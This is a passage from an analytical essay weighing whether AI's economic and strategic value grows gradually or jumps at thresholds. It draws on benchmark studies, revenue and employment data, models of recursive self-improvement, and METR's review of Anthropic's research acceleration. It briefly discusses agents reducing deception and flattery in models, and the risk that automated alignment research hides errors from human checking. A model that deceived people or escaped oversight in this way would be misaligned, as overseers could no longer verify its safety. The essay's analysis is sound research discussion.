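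| End of year | Without the intermediate system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 3 | $7.5 billion | $21 billion |
| 4 | $10 billion | $35 billion |
| 5 | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Without the intermediate system, the final rise equals 36 years of earlier progress, a discontinuity of 35 years. With the intermediate system, value still rises by $65 billion in the last year, but it had been rising by about $15 billion a year, so the discontinuity is only about three years. Christiano's reply works well if intermediate systems are valuable and firms have time to adopt them. If AI passes through the intermediate stage in a few months, those systems make little difference to the discontinuity.

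Firms may also decide to skip that stage. Suppose fitting an AI system into a firm's work costs $150,000 and then saves $60,000 a year. The investment pays for itself in two and a half years. A firm that expects a drop-in worker in two years would lose $30,000 on it, so it waits. Expecting a threshold makes developers spend more, but it makes customers spend less, and because customers wait, more of the gain arrives at once.

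Yudkowsky was skeptical that better AI would shorten the delays much, because he blamed them largely on regulation, bureaucracy and slow adoption by companies and countries. He argued that laws that stop people from building houses will also stop AI from building them, and that perfect translation software wouldn't open borders to trade or workers, because language isn't the only barrier. These barriers are a problem for Aschenbrenner's view as well as Christiano's, and Aschenbrenner accepted that regulation could slow the use of AI in medicine and law.

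Software is easy to copy, so companies could soon run millions of copies of one drop-in worker, especially if they have already built the data centers. AI Impacts doubts that copying can create a jump by itself. A new audio player can spread to every computer, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Copying makes a jump bigger if the new system is far better than what firms were using, which depends on how good the intermediate systems are and how widely firms have adopted them.

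### Slow diffusion or missing abilities

People who agree that firms get less from AI than its test scores suggest still disagree about why. In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technology spreads only as fast as people and organizations can change. Developers may improve a model in months, but someone then has to build useful products with it, and firms can take decades to reorganize around those products. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories.

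Patel calls this explanation "cope for missing capabilities". He argues that AI as capable as a person would spread extremely quickly because it would be easier to take on than a new employee. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and learn from the copies already working there. Employers would also avoid the difficulty of telling good applicants from bad ones, since every copy of a proven model is equally good. Patel borrows a comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants join an economy without waiting for it to reorganize.

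The comparison with immigrants is a good answer to the claim that every new source of labor must spread slowly. But immigrants take jobs that already exist, and a foreign doctor may need years to get a license. An AI that fits into an existing job would at first save its employer roughly a salary, and it would still have to wait for colleagues to answer its messages. To benefit from software that works a hundred times as fast, the firm would have to redesign the process around it, which is the slow kind of change Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Replacing workers could bring a quick gain, and reorganizing could then bring a larger one over many years.

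Patel's argument is also about AI that can learn a job as a person does, which he thinks doesn't exist yet. It therefore doesn't show that today's weaker systems have spread as far as they usefully can. Tracking how firms use a single, unchanged model could help separate the two explanations. If firms kept finding more uses for it for years, slow diffusion would be holding back its value. If their use of AI soon leveled off, then rose within weeks of a better model's release, missing abilities would be the more likely cause.

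## What AI's performance and earnings in real work show

If partial automation is worth little, AI companies should earn little while their systems can do only parts of jobs, and their revenue should grow much faster once the systems can finish whole projects. Occupations where AI only assists should keep most of their workers until AI can do the whole job, and then shrink quickly. If value instead rises gradually with capability, revenue should already be substantial and employment should shift gradually, with no sudden change when AI starts working alone.

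Fast growth is consistent with both views. To tell them apart, we have to know whether growth sped up when AI began to finish whole projects. That requires separate measurements of AI's capability on parts of work, its capability on whole projects, and value.

### Success on separate tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI becomes able to do paid work suddenly or gradually. In a "crashing wave", AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", it gets a little better each year at both short and long tasks.

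The researchers kept the O\*NET tasks on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. They collected up to two examples for each of 6,648 tasks, and five of 41 models attempted each example. People experienced in the work rated the answers more than 60,000 times on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means a manager would accept the answer without edits. 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

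Task length made surprisingly little difference. Making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate from 60% to about 53%, and in half of the 22 groups of occupations, length had no clear effect. The slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated for METR's data, which are mostly about software, implies a drop from 60% to about 34%. A crashing wave is therefore more plausible in programming than in most office work.

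Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%. The researchers prefer to measure progress by the success rate on a given task, which rose by eight to ten percentage points a year. Progress looks extremely fast when measured by task length, because the length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. But the success rate depended little on length, so a small gain in success was enough to double the length. In March, a preliminary version of the study by Mertens and colleagues had found much the same pattern with fewer than a third as many ratings.

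This is good evidence that *C* doesn't jump on most written tasks, but value could still jump when AI can do a whole job. Suppose a job has ten such tasks, AI has to get all of them right, and its errors are independent. If it succeeds at each task 60% of the time, it gets all ten right 0.6% of the time. At 70% per task, that rises to 3%. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, which they consider optimistic. AI would then get all ten right between 28% and 74% of the time, a steep rise, but spread over several years.

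The study also gives some support to the idea that many jobs have similar thresholds. Counting only written tasks, AI's average success rate ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. If AI improves by eight to ten percentage points a year, the occupations where it does worst are only about two years behind those where it does best.

However, the researchers gave the models all the information they needed and asked for answers of no more than 700 words. The models didn't have to open files, use software or talk to anyone. A bookkeeper's search for a missing invoice would be very hard to test this way, and work like that may be why employers still need a person in the job.

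*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether AI models could produce finished pieces of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own jobs, covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Successive models improved roughly linearly, and by October 2025 the best were approaching the experts in quality. The researchers work for OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, but broad, gradual improvement in AI would also produce a linear trend.

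### How long a task agents can finish

METR's *time horizon* metric, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, covers a longer period. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at four minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

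Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but within weeks considered that much too conservative. Still, the step between the two Claude models is small by AI Impacts' measure, which only counts discontinuities of at least ten years. Going from five hours to 12 takes about one and a quarter doublings, or nine months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Subtracting the time that actually passed leaves a discontinuity of about half a year. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would make the discontinuity only about two years.

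The interval is wide because METR has few tasks that are hard enough for the newest models. Its expanded set had 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those 31 (METR, 2026). In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

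A 50% success rate can also hide sharp thresholds. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord's half-life model averages over these differences, but a buyer who needs just one of those tasks may see AI go from useless to dependable with a single new model.

METR also explains why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any eight-hour day of work. The human times come from people who are as new to the project as a freelancer would be, and an experienced employee would need less time. Most jobs also involve working with other people and toward goals that no program can score. Agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

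METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. If the last tasks in a job often require judgment, scores on coding tests could greatly overstate AI's ability to do the whole job.

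#### Benchmarks and everyday work

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports figures OpenAI published on tasks its own researchers give to agents. Between March and October 2026, the share agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The researchers also changed what they delegated, so better task selection may explain some of the improvement.

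In October, these agents did 11 percentage points worse when the task was twice as long. That drop is larger than the one Mertens and colleagues found for tasks ten times as long, which is another sign that thresholds are sharper in software than in other written work.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He estimates from benchmark scores that the best AI in September should have been able to complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. He calculates that this was 133 times the actual figure inside OpenAI and 177 times the actual figure inside Google, which implies tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

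The size of that gap is uncertain because the 26.7-hour figure was extrapolated from other scores, not measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that researchers may delegate tasks nobody could complete as described. But Mertens and colleagues also found a short horizon at this level of reliability, never more than about five minutes for the models in their study, which go up to 2025. A company that needs 80% reliability from an agent working alone may therefore be much earlier on the value curve than the best-known charts suggest.

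### Success on whole projects

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) is the closest test of the claim about complete work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals a total of over 6,000 hours. According to The Decoder, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000, an average of $600 per project. Human judges compare each AI result with the professional's. The main score, the *automation rate*, is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good, so a nearly acceptable result adds nothing to the score.

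UNU's *Beyond the Hype* gives the scores at the October 2025 launch, when the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The later scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Model | Length of software task at 50% success | Whole freelance projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 4.2% |
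| GPT-5.5 | – | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 15.8% |

Import AI (2026) gives the latest score, from July 2026, as 16.1%. In nine months, the best result rose from six projects to 38. If each project had ten independent parts that all had to go right, this increase would require success on each part to rise only from 69% to 83%. The rise on whole projects started late and is steep, as the *pⁿ* formula would predict, but it came through several intermediate models, with no obvious jump.

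The center also improved the software around the newer models, so better models aren't the only cause. One agent now does the work and another reviews it as a demanding client would. The first agent revises the work until the reviewer is satisfied or the money runs out. Each project can take up to 24 hours. The budget was normally $50, but the center allowed $150 for Fable 5, the model with the highest score.

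Those costs show roughly what whole-project automation was worth by July. If an attempt uses the full $150 and a freelancer charges $600, the AI has to succeed more than 25% of the time to be worth trying, even if checking is free. Fable 5 succeeded 15.8% of the time, so a client who tried it on random projects and hired a freelancer after each failure would spend more on average than one who hired a freelancer from the start. A client who knew which projects suited AI, or whose attempts cost much less than $150, could already save money.

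The center found that AI was no less likely to succeed at freelance projects that take professionals longer. Models could finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game. So we can't use the time-horizon trend to predict when AI will be able to do the remaining projects.

AI judges can also make progress look faster than it is. The center built an automated judge that matched human judges on earlier models, but it accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of the projects from two newer models, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. Anyone who used it alone might have reported a jump in performance that came mostly from the judge's leniency. Human verdicts are also a better guide to value, because a client has to use the result.

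Even a perfect score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI can fully replace freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Somebody has already found the client, agreed on what the client wants and gathered the files. A designer who works for one company for years also has to remember what colleagues liked last time.

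### What AI is worth before it can work alone

In 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced software developers worked on real tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. AI slowed the developers down by 19%, though they believed it had made them faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* repeats the 19% result.

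This fits the premise that partial automation is worth little, at least for experts who knew their code well and used the tools of early 2025. The AI could write much of the code, but the experts spent more time prompting, waiting for and correcting it than it saved them.

In February 2026, METR reported on its attempt to repeat the trial with later tools. Many developers didn't want to work without AI, even for pay, and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most, which made the comparison unreliable. The estimates had moved toward a gain in speed, but they were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The refusals suggest that developers had come to value AI highly before it could do their jobs, although the first trial showed that they can be wrong about how much time it saves.

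OpenAI's researchers seem to value AI agents very highly. The Rundown AI reports that the median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. These agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, so an agent can be worth a lot to its users without fully automating their work.

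But this is weak evidence about ordinary firms. The trade was hypothetical, OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its staff know better than most how to use agents. The researchers also complained about the agents' poor judgment and "AI slop". Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents did well on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. Researchers can gain from agents that can't replace them by handing over the first kind of work and keeping the second.

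Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Because a task counts only once Claude does most of it, a steady rise in Claude's share of many tasks from 40% to 60% could appear as a sudden jump in the estimate. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the separate question of whether the research itself has sped up.

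### What AI companies earn

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Over the same period, the best AI could complete only about a sixth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Most of OpenAI's revenue must therefore come from AI that helps people or does parts of their work, which is strong evidence against the premise that partial automation is worth little.

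It is harder to tell whether revenue growth sped up when agents began finishing tasks alone. Revenue nearly tripled in one year, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading companies' revenue was already growing at historically fast rates in 2025. The latest figures, if anything, show a slowdown. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

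Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI's customers may have switched to a rival. But OpenAI saw no general surge in sales that fall, even though its agents were twice as likely as in March to finish a task of two to four hours. Someone who believes in a threshold can answer that a 46% success rate is still on the flat part of the curve. As long as AI fails at most whole projects, slow growth doesn't rule out a later leap in revenue.

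Accounting differences can also create an apparent jump in revenue. In September 2026, many outlets reported annualized revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI. Axios later explained, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026), that this figure included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion would wrongly suggest that revenue fell sharply. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic without adjusting for the difference in accounting is just as misleading.

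#### Why revenue is a poor measure of value

When prices fall, revenue can understate growth in use. If a company cuts the price of a task from $10 to $1 and customers buy thirty times as many, its revenue only triples. If AI became able to do whole jobs just as competition cut prices to a tenth, the value to customers might jump while revenue stayed on trend.

Limited computing supply has a similar effect. A company without spare chips can't serve new customers however good its model is, so its revenue may track data center construction instead of demand. If a much better model came out during a shortage, the first sign might be higher prices or tighter usage limits. Slow adoption can also spread the gains from crossing a sharp threshold over years, as it has with driverless taxis.

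Users also get value they don't pay for. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI gave US consumers a surplus of $172 billion a year by early 2026, more than three times OpenAI's annualized revenue in November. About 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch. Researchers generally estimate this kind of surplus by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a product, so the figure is rough. But it is further evidence that people valued AI long before it could do most jobs.

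These numbers could also support the threshold view. If the world's knowledge workers earn $20 trillion a year, as in the earlier calculation, $50 billion is 0.25% of their pay. Adding the US consumer surplus brings the total to about 1%. Both shares are far below AI's success rates, which are 60% or 70% on written tasks and 16% on whole freelance projects. Some of the difference comes from slow adoption, low prices and work that the tests leave out. The rest could be value that AI will add only when it can do whole jobs, but we can't separate the two using current revenue figures.

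### What has happened to jobs

The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). The report found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs.

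The report names AI as a possible cause, and the data can't support a stronger claim. The figure of 1.5 million depends on how well the old trend would have predicted employment without AI. Interest rates had also risen sharply by 2023, and many technology companies had hired more people during the pandemic than they later needed. GPT-4 was one month old in April 2023 and could do software tasks of about four minutes, so AI can hardly explain the beginning of the decline. Estimating AI's part in the rest would require comparing occupations that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't.

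The lack of layoffs fits gradual automation. If a company has ten bookkeepers and its software does a little more of their work each year, it can wait for people to leave and not replace them. If AI had suddenly become able to do their whole job, we would expect more of them to lose their jobs at once. But managers might also stop hiring because they are cautious about the economy, or because they expect AI to do the work soon and don't want to train new people.

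Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. That is less than one in a thousand US jobs. The count omits AI-driven cuts that companies didn't attribute to AI, but it may include cuts that companies would have made anyway and blamed on AI because automation sounds better to investors than falling sales.

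The difference between AI assisting workers and replacing them is clearest among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large payroll company to track employment since the spread of generative AI. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while more experienced workers in the same occupations had kept their jobs. The declines were concentrated where people mostly use AI to automate work, and employment held up better where they use it to help them do the work.

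This pattern could be gradual, with each improvement in AI removing a few more junior jobs. It could also come from a series of thresholds, if junior employees' work consists of fewer and simpler tasks that AI can finish completely. Either way, employers seem to have started hiring fewer people in some occupations well before AI could do most whole projects. A sudden break across the whole economy would add to these earlier losses, but the employment figures don't show one so far.

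## AI research and political power without human workers

When AI does AI research, each improvement can help find the next one, whereas automating a firm's bookkeeping saves a salary without making the software better. Political and military power, unlike sales, depends on being ahead of a rival, and a small lead can settle a contest. AI's strategic value may therefore have sharper thresholds than its sales do.

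### When improvements lead to more improvements

Suppose that each improvement in AI leads to *k* further improvements on average, because better AI is better at research. An improvement that a person finds leads to *k* more, those lead to *k²*, and so on:

*total = 1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)*

The total is 2 improvements when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Raising *k* from 0 to 0.9 adds nine improvements, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds ninety more. Once *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit.

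Yudkowsky compares this process to the chain reaction in uranium. In the first reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced about 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled about every two minutes. He thinks a small improvement could likewise take AI research from needing a constant supply of human ideas to running by itself.

How sudden this would be depends on how long each round takes. Two minutes was enough for more than a thousand rounds in the reactor. If a round of AI research took a week, a *k* of 1.0006 would double the number of improvements per round only every 22 years. With monthly rounds, one initial improvement leads to these totals, counting itself:

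| *k* | After one year | After five years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 11 | 45 | 100 |
| 1 | 12 | 60 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 13 | 82 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 21 | 3,035 | no limit |

Raising *k* from 0.99 to 1.01 greatly changes the long-run outcome but has little effect in the first year. The takeoff is abrupt only if *k* rises well above 1 or the rounds are very short.

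In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. If *k* rises gradually, it passes 0.5 and 0.9 on the way to 1. At 0.9, each human idea eventually leads to ten improvements, so progress is already ten times as fast as people could manage alone. He expects runaway growth too, but after a visible build-up.

He also considers the objection that some systems fizzle out after a few improvements while slightly better ones keep going. He thinks this is basically the claim that general intelligence has a critical threshold, which needs separate evidence. That seems right, because the formula only describes what happens at a given *k* and gives no reason to expect *k* itself to jump from 0.5 to 1.1.

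*k* may also fall as researchers use up the easiest ideas, so a process that starts above the threshold can still die out. If *k* starts at 1.1 but drops by 0.01 each round, the total comes to about 36, less than if *k* were 0.99 throughout.

Feedback is a separate mechanism from the speed-up that comes from removing the last slow person from a process. Suppose a laboratory finds 12 improvements a year, and 24 once it no longer has to wait for people. If the improvements don't help with research, it will still find 24 a year a decade later. If each year's improvements make the next year's research 20% faster, it will find 149 a year by then. A laboratory with the same feedback that still had to wait for people would find 74. So feedback can become powerful before full automation, and full automation doesn't guarantee that *k* exceeds 1.

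### Computing power and experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI research the tests run on computers. Even a million AI systems doing research would soon be waiting for results if the laboratory had no more chips than before.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple formula to estimate how much this matters. It gives researchers' work and computing for experiments equal importance:

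*rate of discovery = √(labor × computing for experiments)*

With ten times as much labor and the same computing power, the laboratory makes discoveries only about three times as fast. It needs a hundred times as much labor to make them ten times as fast.

Cotra then worked backward from a doubling in the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Some progress comes from training models with more computing power, which AI researchers don't speed up. The rest comes from more efficient methods, so the discovery of such methods must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. She allowed for a range of two to three, which implies four to nine times as much labor. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, so she settled on about ten times as much, with a lot of uncertainty.

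Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In 2025, METR found that developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

Cotra's formula sets the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments at one, so more labor always helps. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the two still had equal weight, even unlimited labor could only double the rate of discovery. A speed-up of two to three times would already be at or above that limit, so if Cotra's estimate is right, experiments haven't been such a strict bottleneck so far. But the limit could still be fairly close. If experiments had a weight of a fifth instead of a half, unlimited labor would make discovery at most five times as fast.

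Coding is only part of AI research. In a discussion of Thomas Kwa's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, one commenter considered a case in which coding used to take half of the researchers' time and their other work is essential. The researchers could then make good use of at most twice as much code, however fast AI wrote it. By this reasoning, the amount of code Anthropic produces could greatly overstate its research progress.

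### How far AI research is automated

The best outside evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

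The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate was a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that Anthropic's models may be less specialized for benchmarks than other companies' models.

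METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. However, METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

A doubling of the pace is important, but it is too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Two years of progress in one year is a discontinuity of one year, and the minimum is ten. The doubling is also weak evidence about *k*, because a tool that made every researcher faster but never improved could double the pace once and then have no further effect. Feedback would produce a speed-up that kept growing, which one year of data can't establish.

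The result still surprised many people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Mowshowitz and Cotra both say that a naive extrapolation puts extremely powerful AI less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the part a skeptic would most want to read is the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted.

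#### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its main safety policy, includes a threshold for AI-driven progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI.

In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

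Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed it, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

This threshold is set by a policy, and AI's value doesn't have to change when the speed-up goes from 1.9 to 2.0. But it draws attention to the period before full automation. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Anyone who expects nearly all the value to come from full automation could make the same mistake.

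OpenAI uses a different measure in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It says that, compared with 2024, Astra has about the same effect as giving each of its researchers another very capable research engineer as an assistant. This describes AI that complements researchers rather than replacing them.

### Whether judgment is the missing task

AI already does well at research when a test can score the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in language models. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model less capable.

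The agents' best methods greatly reduced all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' methods also did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are, because the people each had to submit a method without being able to keep refining it against the results. The study also used problems that benchmarks already measured. Someone had already decided what counted as deception and how to detect it, which may be the harder part of the research.

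#### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that harder part more directly by asking AI models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. A model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and preferred one proposal by at least two points out of five.

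Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Giving Fable 5 more time to reason raised its score from 48% to 60%.

Baig and colleagues found two common causes of failure. Changing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

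In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored close to chance, and Astra scored below it. So research judgment, at least as this test measures it, doesn't seem to have improved along with the models' other abilities.

With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random could easily score 40% or 60%, so small differences between models mean little. Before the discussions and the filtering for confident answers, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, so an experienced researcher may not predict a colleague's opinion on an ordinary pair of proposals much better than chance.

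Other tests support this. *IdeaTaste* (2026) checks whether AI agents' proposals anticipate papers that people later write. A proposal that matches no later paper may still be a good idea that nobody else pursued. But experts who didn't know whether each idea came from AI or people judged these unmatched proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers the agents had failed to anticipate.

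*Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study in which agents worked on the same questions as two research papers, and the people who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of research. The study covered only five runs, though a second model failed in the same ways. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the institute's own tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

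#### What poor judgment costs

Judgment is a good candidate for the task that AI can't do, but AI has still sped up research. People supply the judgment while AI does more of the rest, as in the O-ring model, where workers concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do.

Better judgment also makes the same computing gradually more productive, with no threshold at which judgment suddenly becomes valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals, of which ten are good, and enough computing to test 20. If it picks at random, it will test two good ones on average. If a judge correctly classifies 60% of proposals and the laboratory tests only those the judge likes, it will test about three good ones. At 77% accuracy, it will test more than five.

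This changes if nobody can tell afterward whether the research was right. In the example, experiments show which proposals were good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such a check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A laboratory could then be wrongly confident that its next model is safe.

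So the need for judgment may slow safety research more than capability research, where a benchmark often shows whether an idea worked. If *k* approaches 1 for capability research first, AI could become much more powerful while checking it still depends on people.

### Being ahead of rivals

A company can sell a lot of accounting software that is slightly worse than its competitor's, but an army that is slightly worse than its enemy may lose everything. In a simple model of battle that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, each side loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies still fighting. If 100 soldiers fight 100 others who are equally effective, the sides destroy each other. If one side's soldiers are 1% more effective, that side wins with about ten survivors, and if they are 20% more effective, it wins with about 41.

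The threshold here is the rival's strength, and human level has no special importance. Steady progress on both sides can leave the balance unchanged for decades and then tip it when one side pulls slightly ahead. Real wars are much less predictable than those in the model. The stronger side may not know it is ahead, and a weaker country with nuclear weapons can still do terrible damage, which makes a small lead less useful.

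Feedback in AI research could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. If capability doubles every year, a company three months ahead of its rival is 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the company eight times as capable. This gives AI companies a reason to keep their methods secret and to use their best systems for research before selling them.

Christiano answers that earlier, weaker systems would already give large military advantages. A country that ignored them would fall behind long before anyone had AI that could win a war by itself, so rivals would have a warning and a reason to respond. This makes a jump from equality to total dominance less likely.

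Christiano's argument depends on armies adopting the weaker systems, however. A military that takes ten years to buy new equipment might still be using its old weapons when an opponent gets much better AI, just as a firm may wait for the drop-in worker and never use the weaker AI that comes before it. The argument also implies that the balance of power could start to shift earlier than people expect, even if gradually.

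### Ruling without people's cooperation

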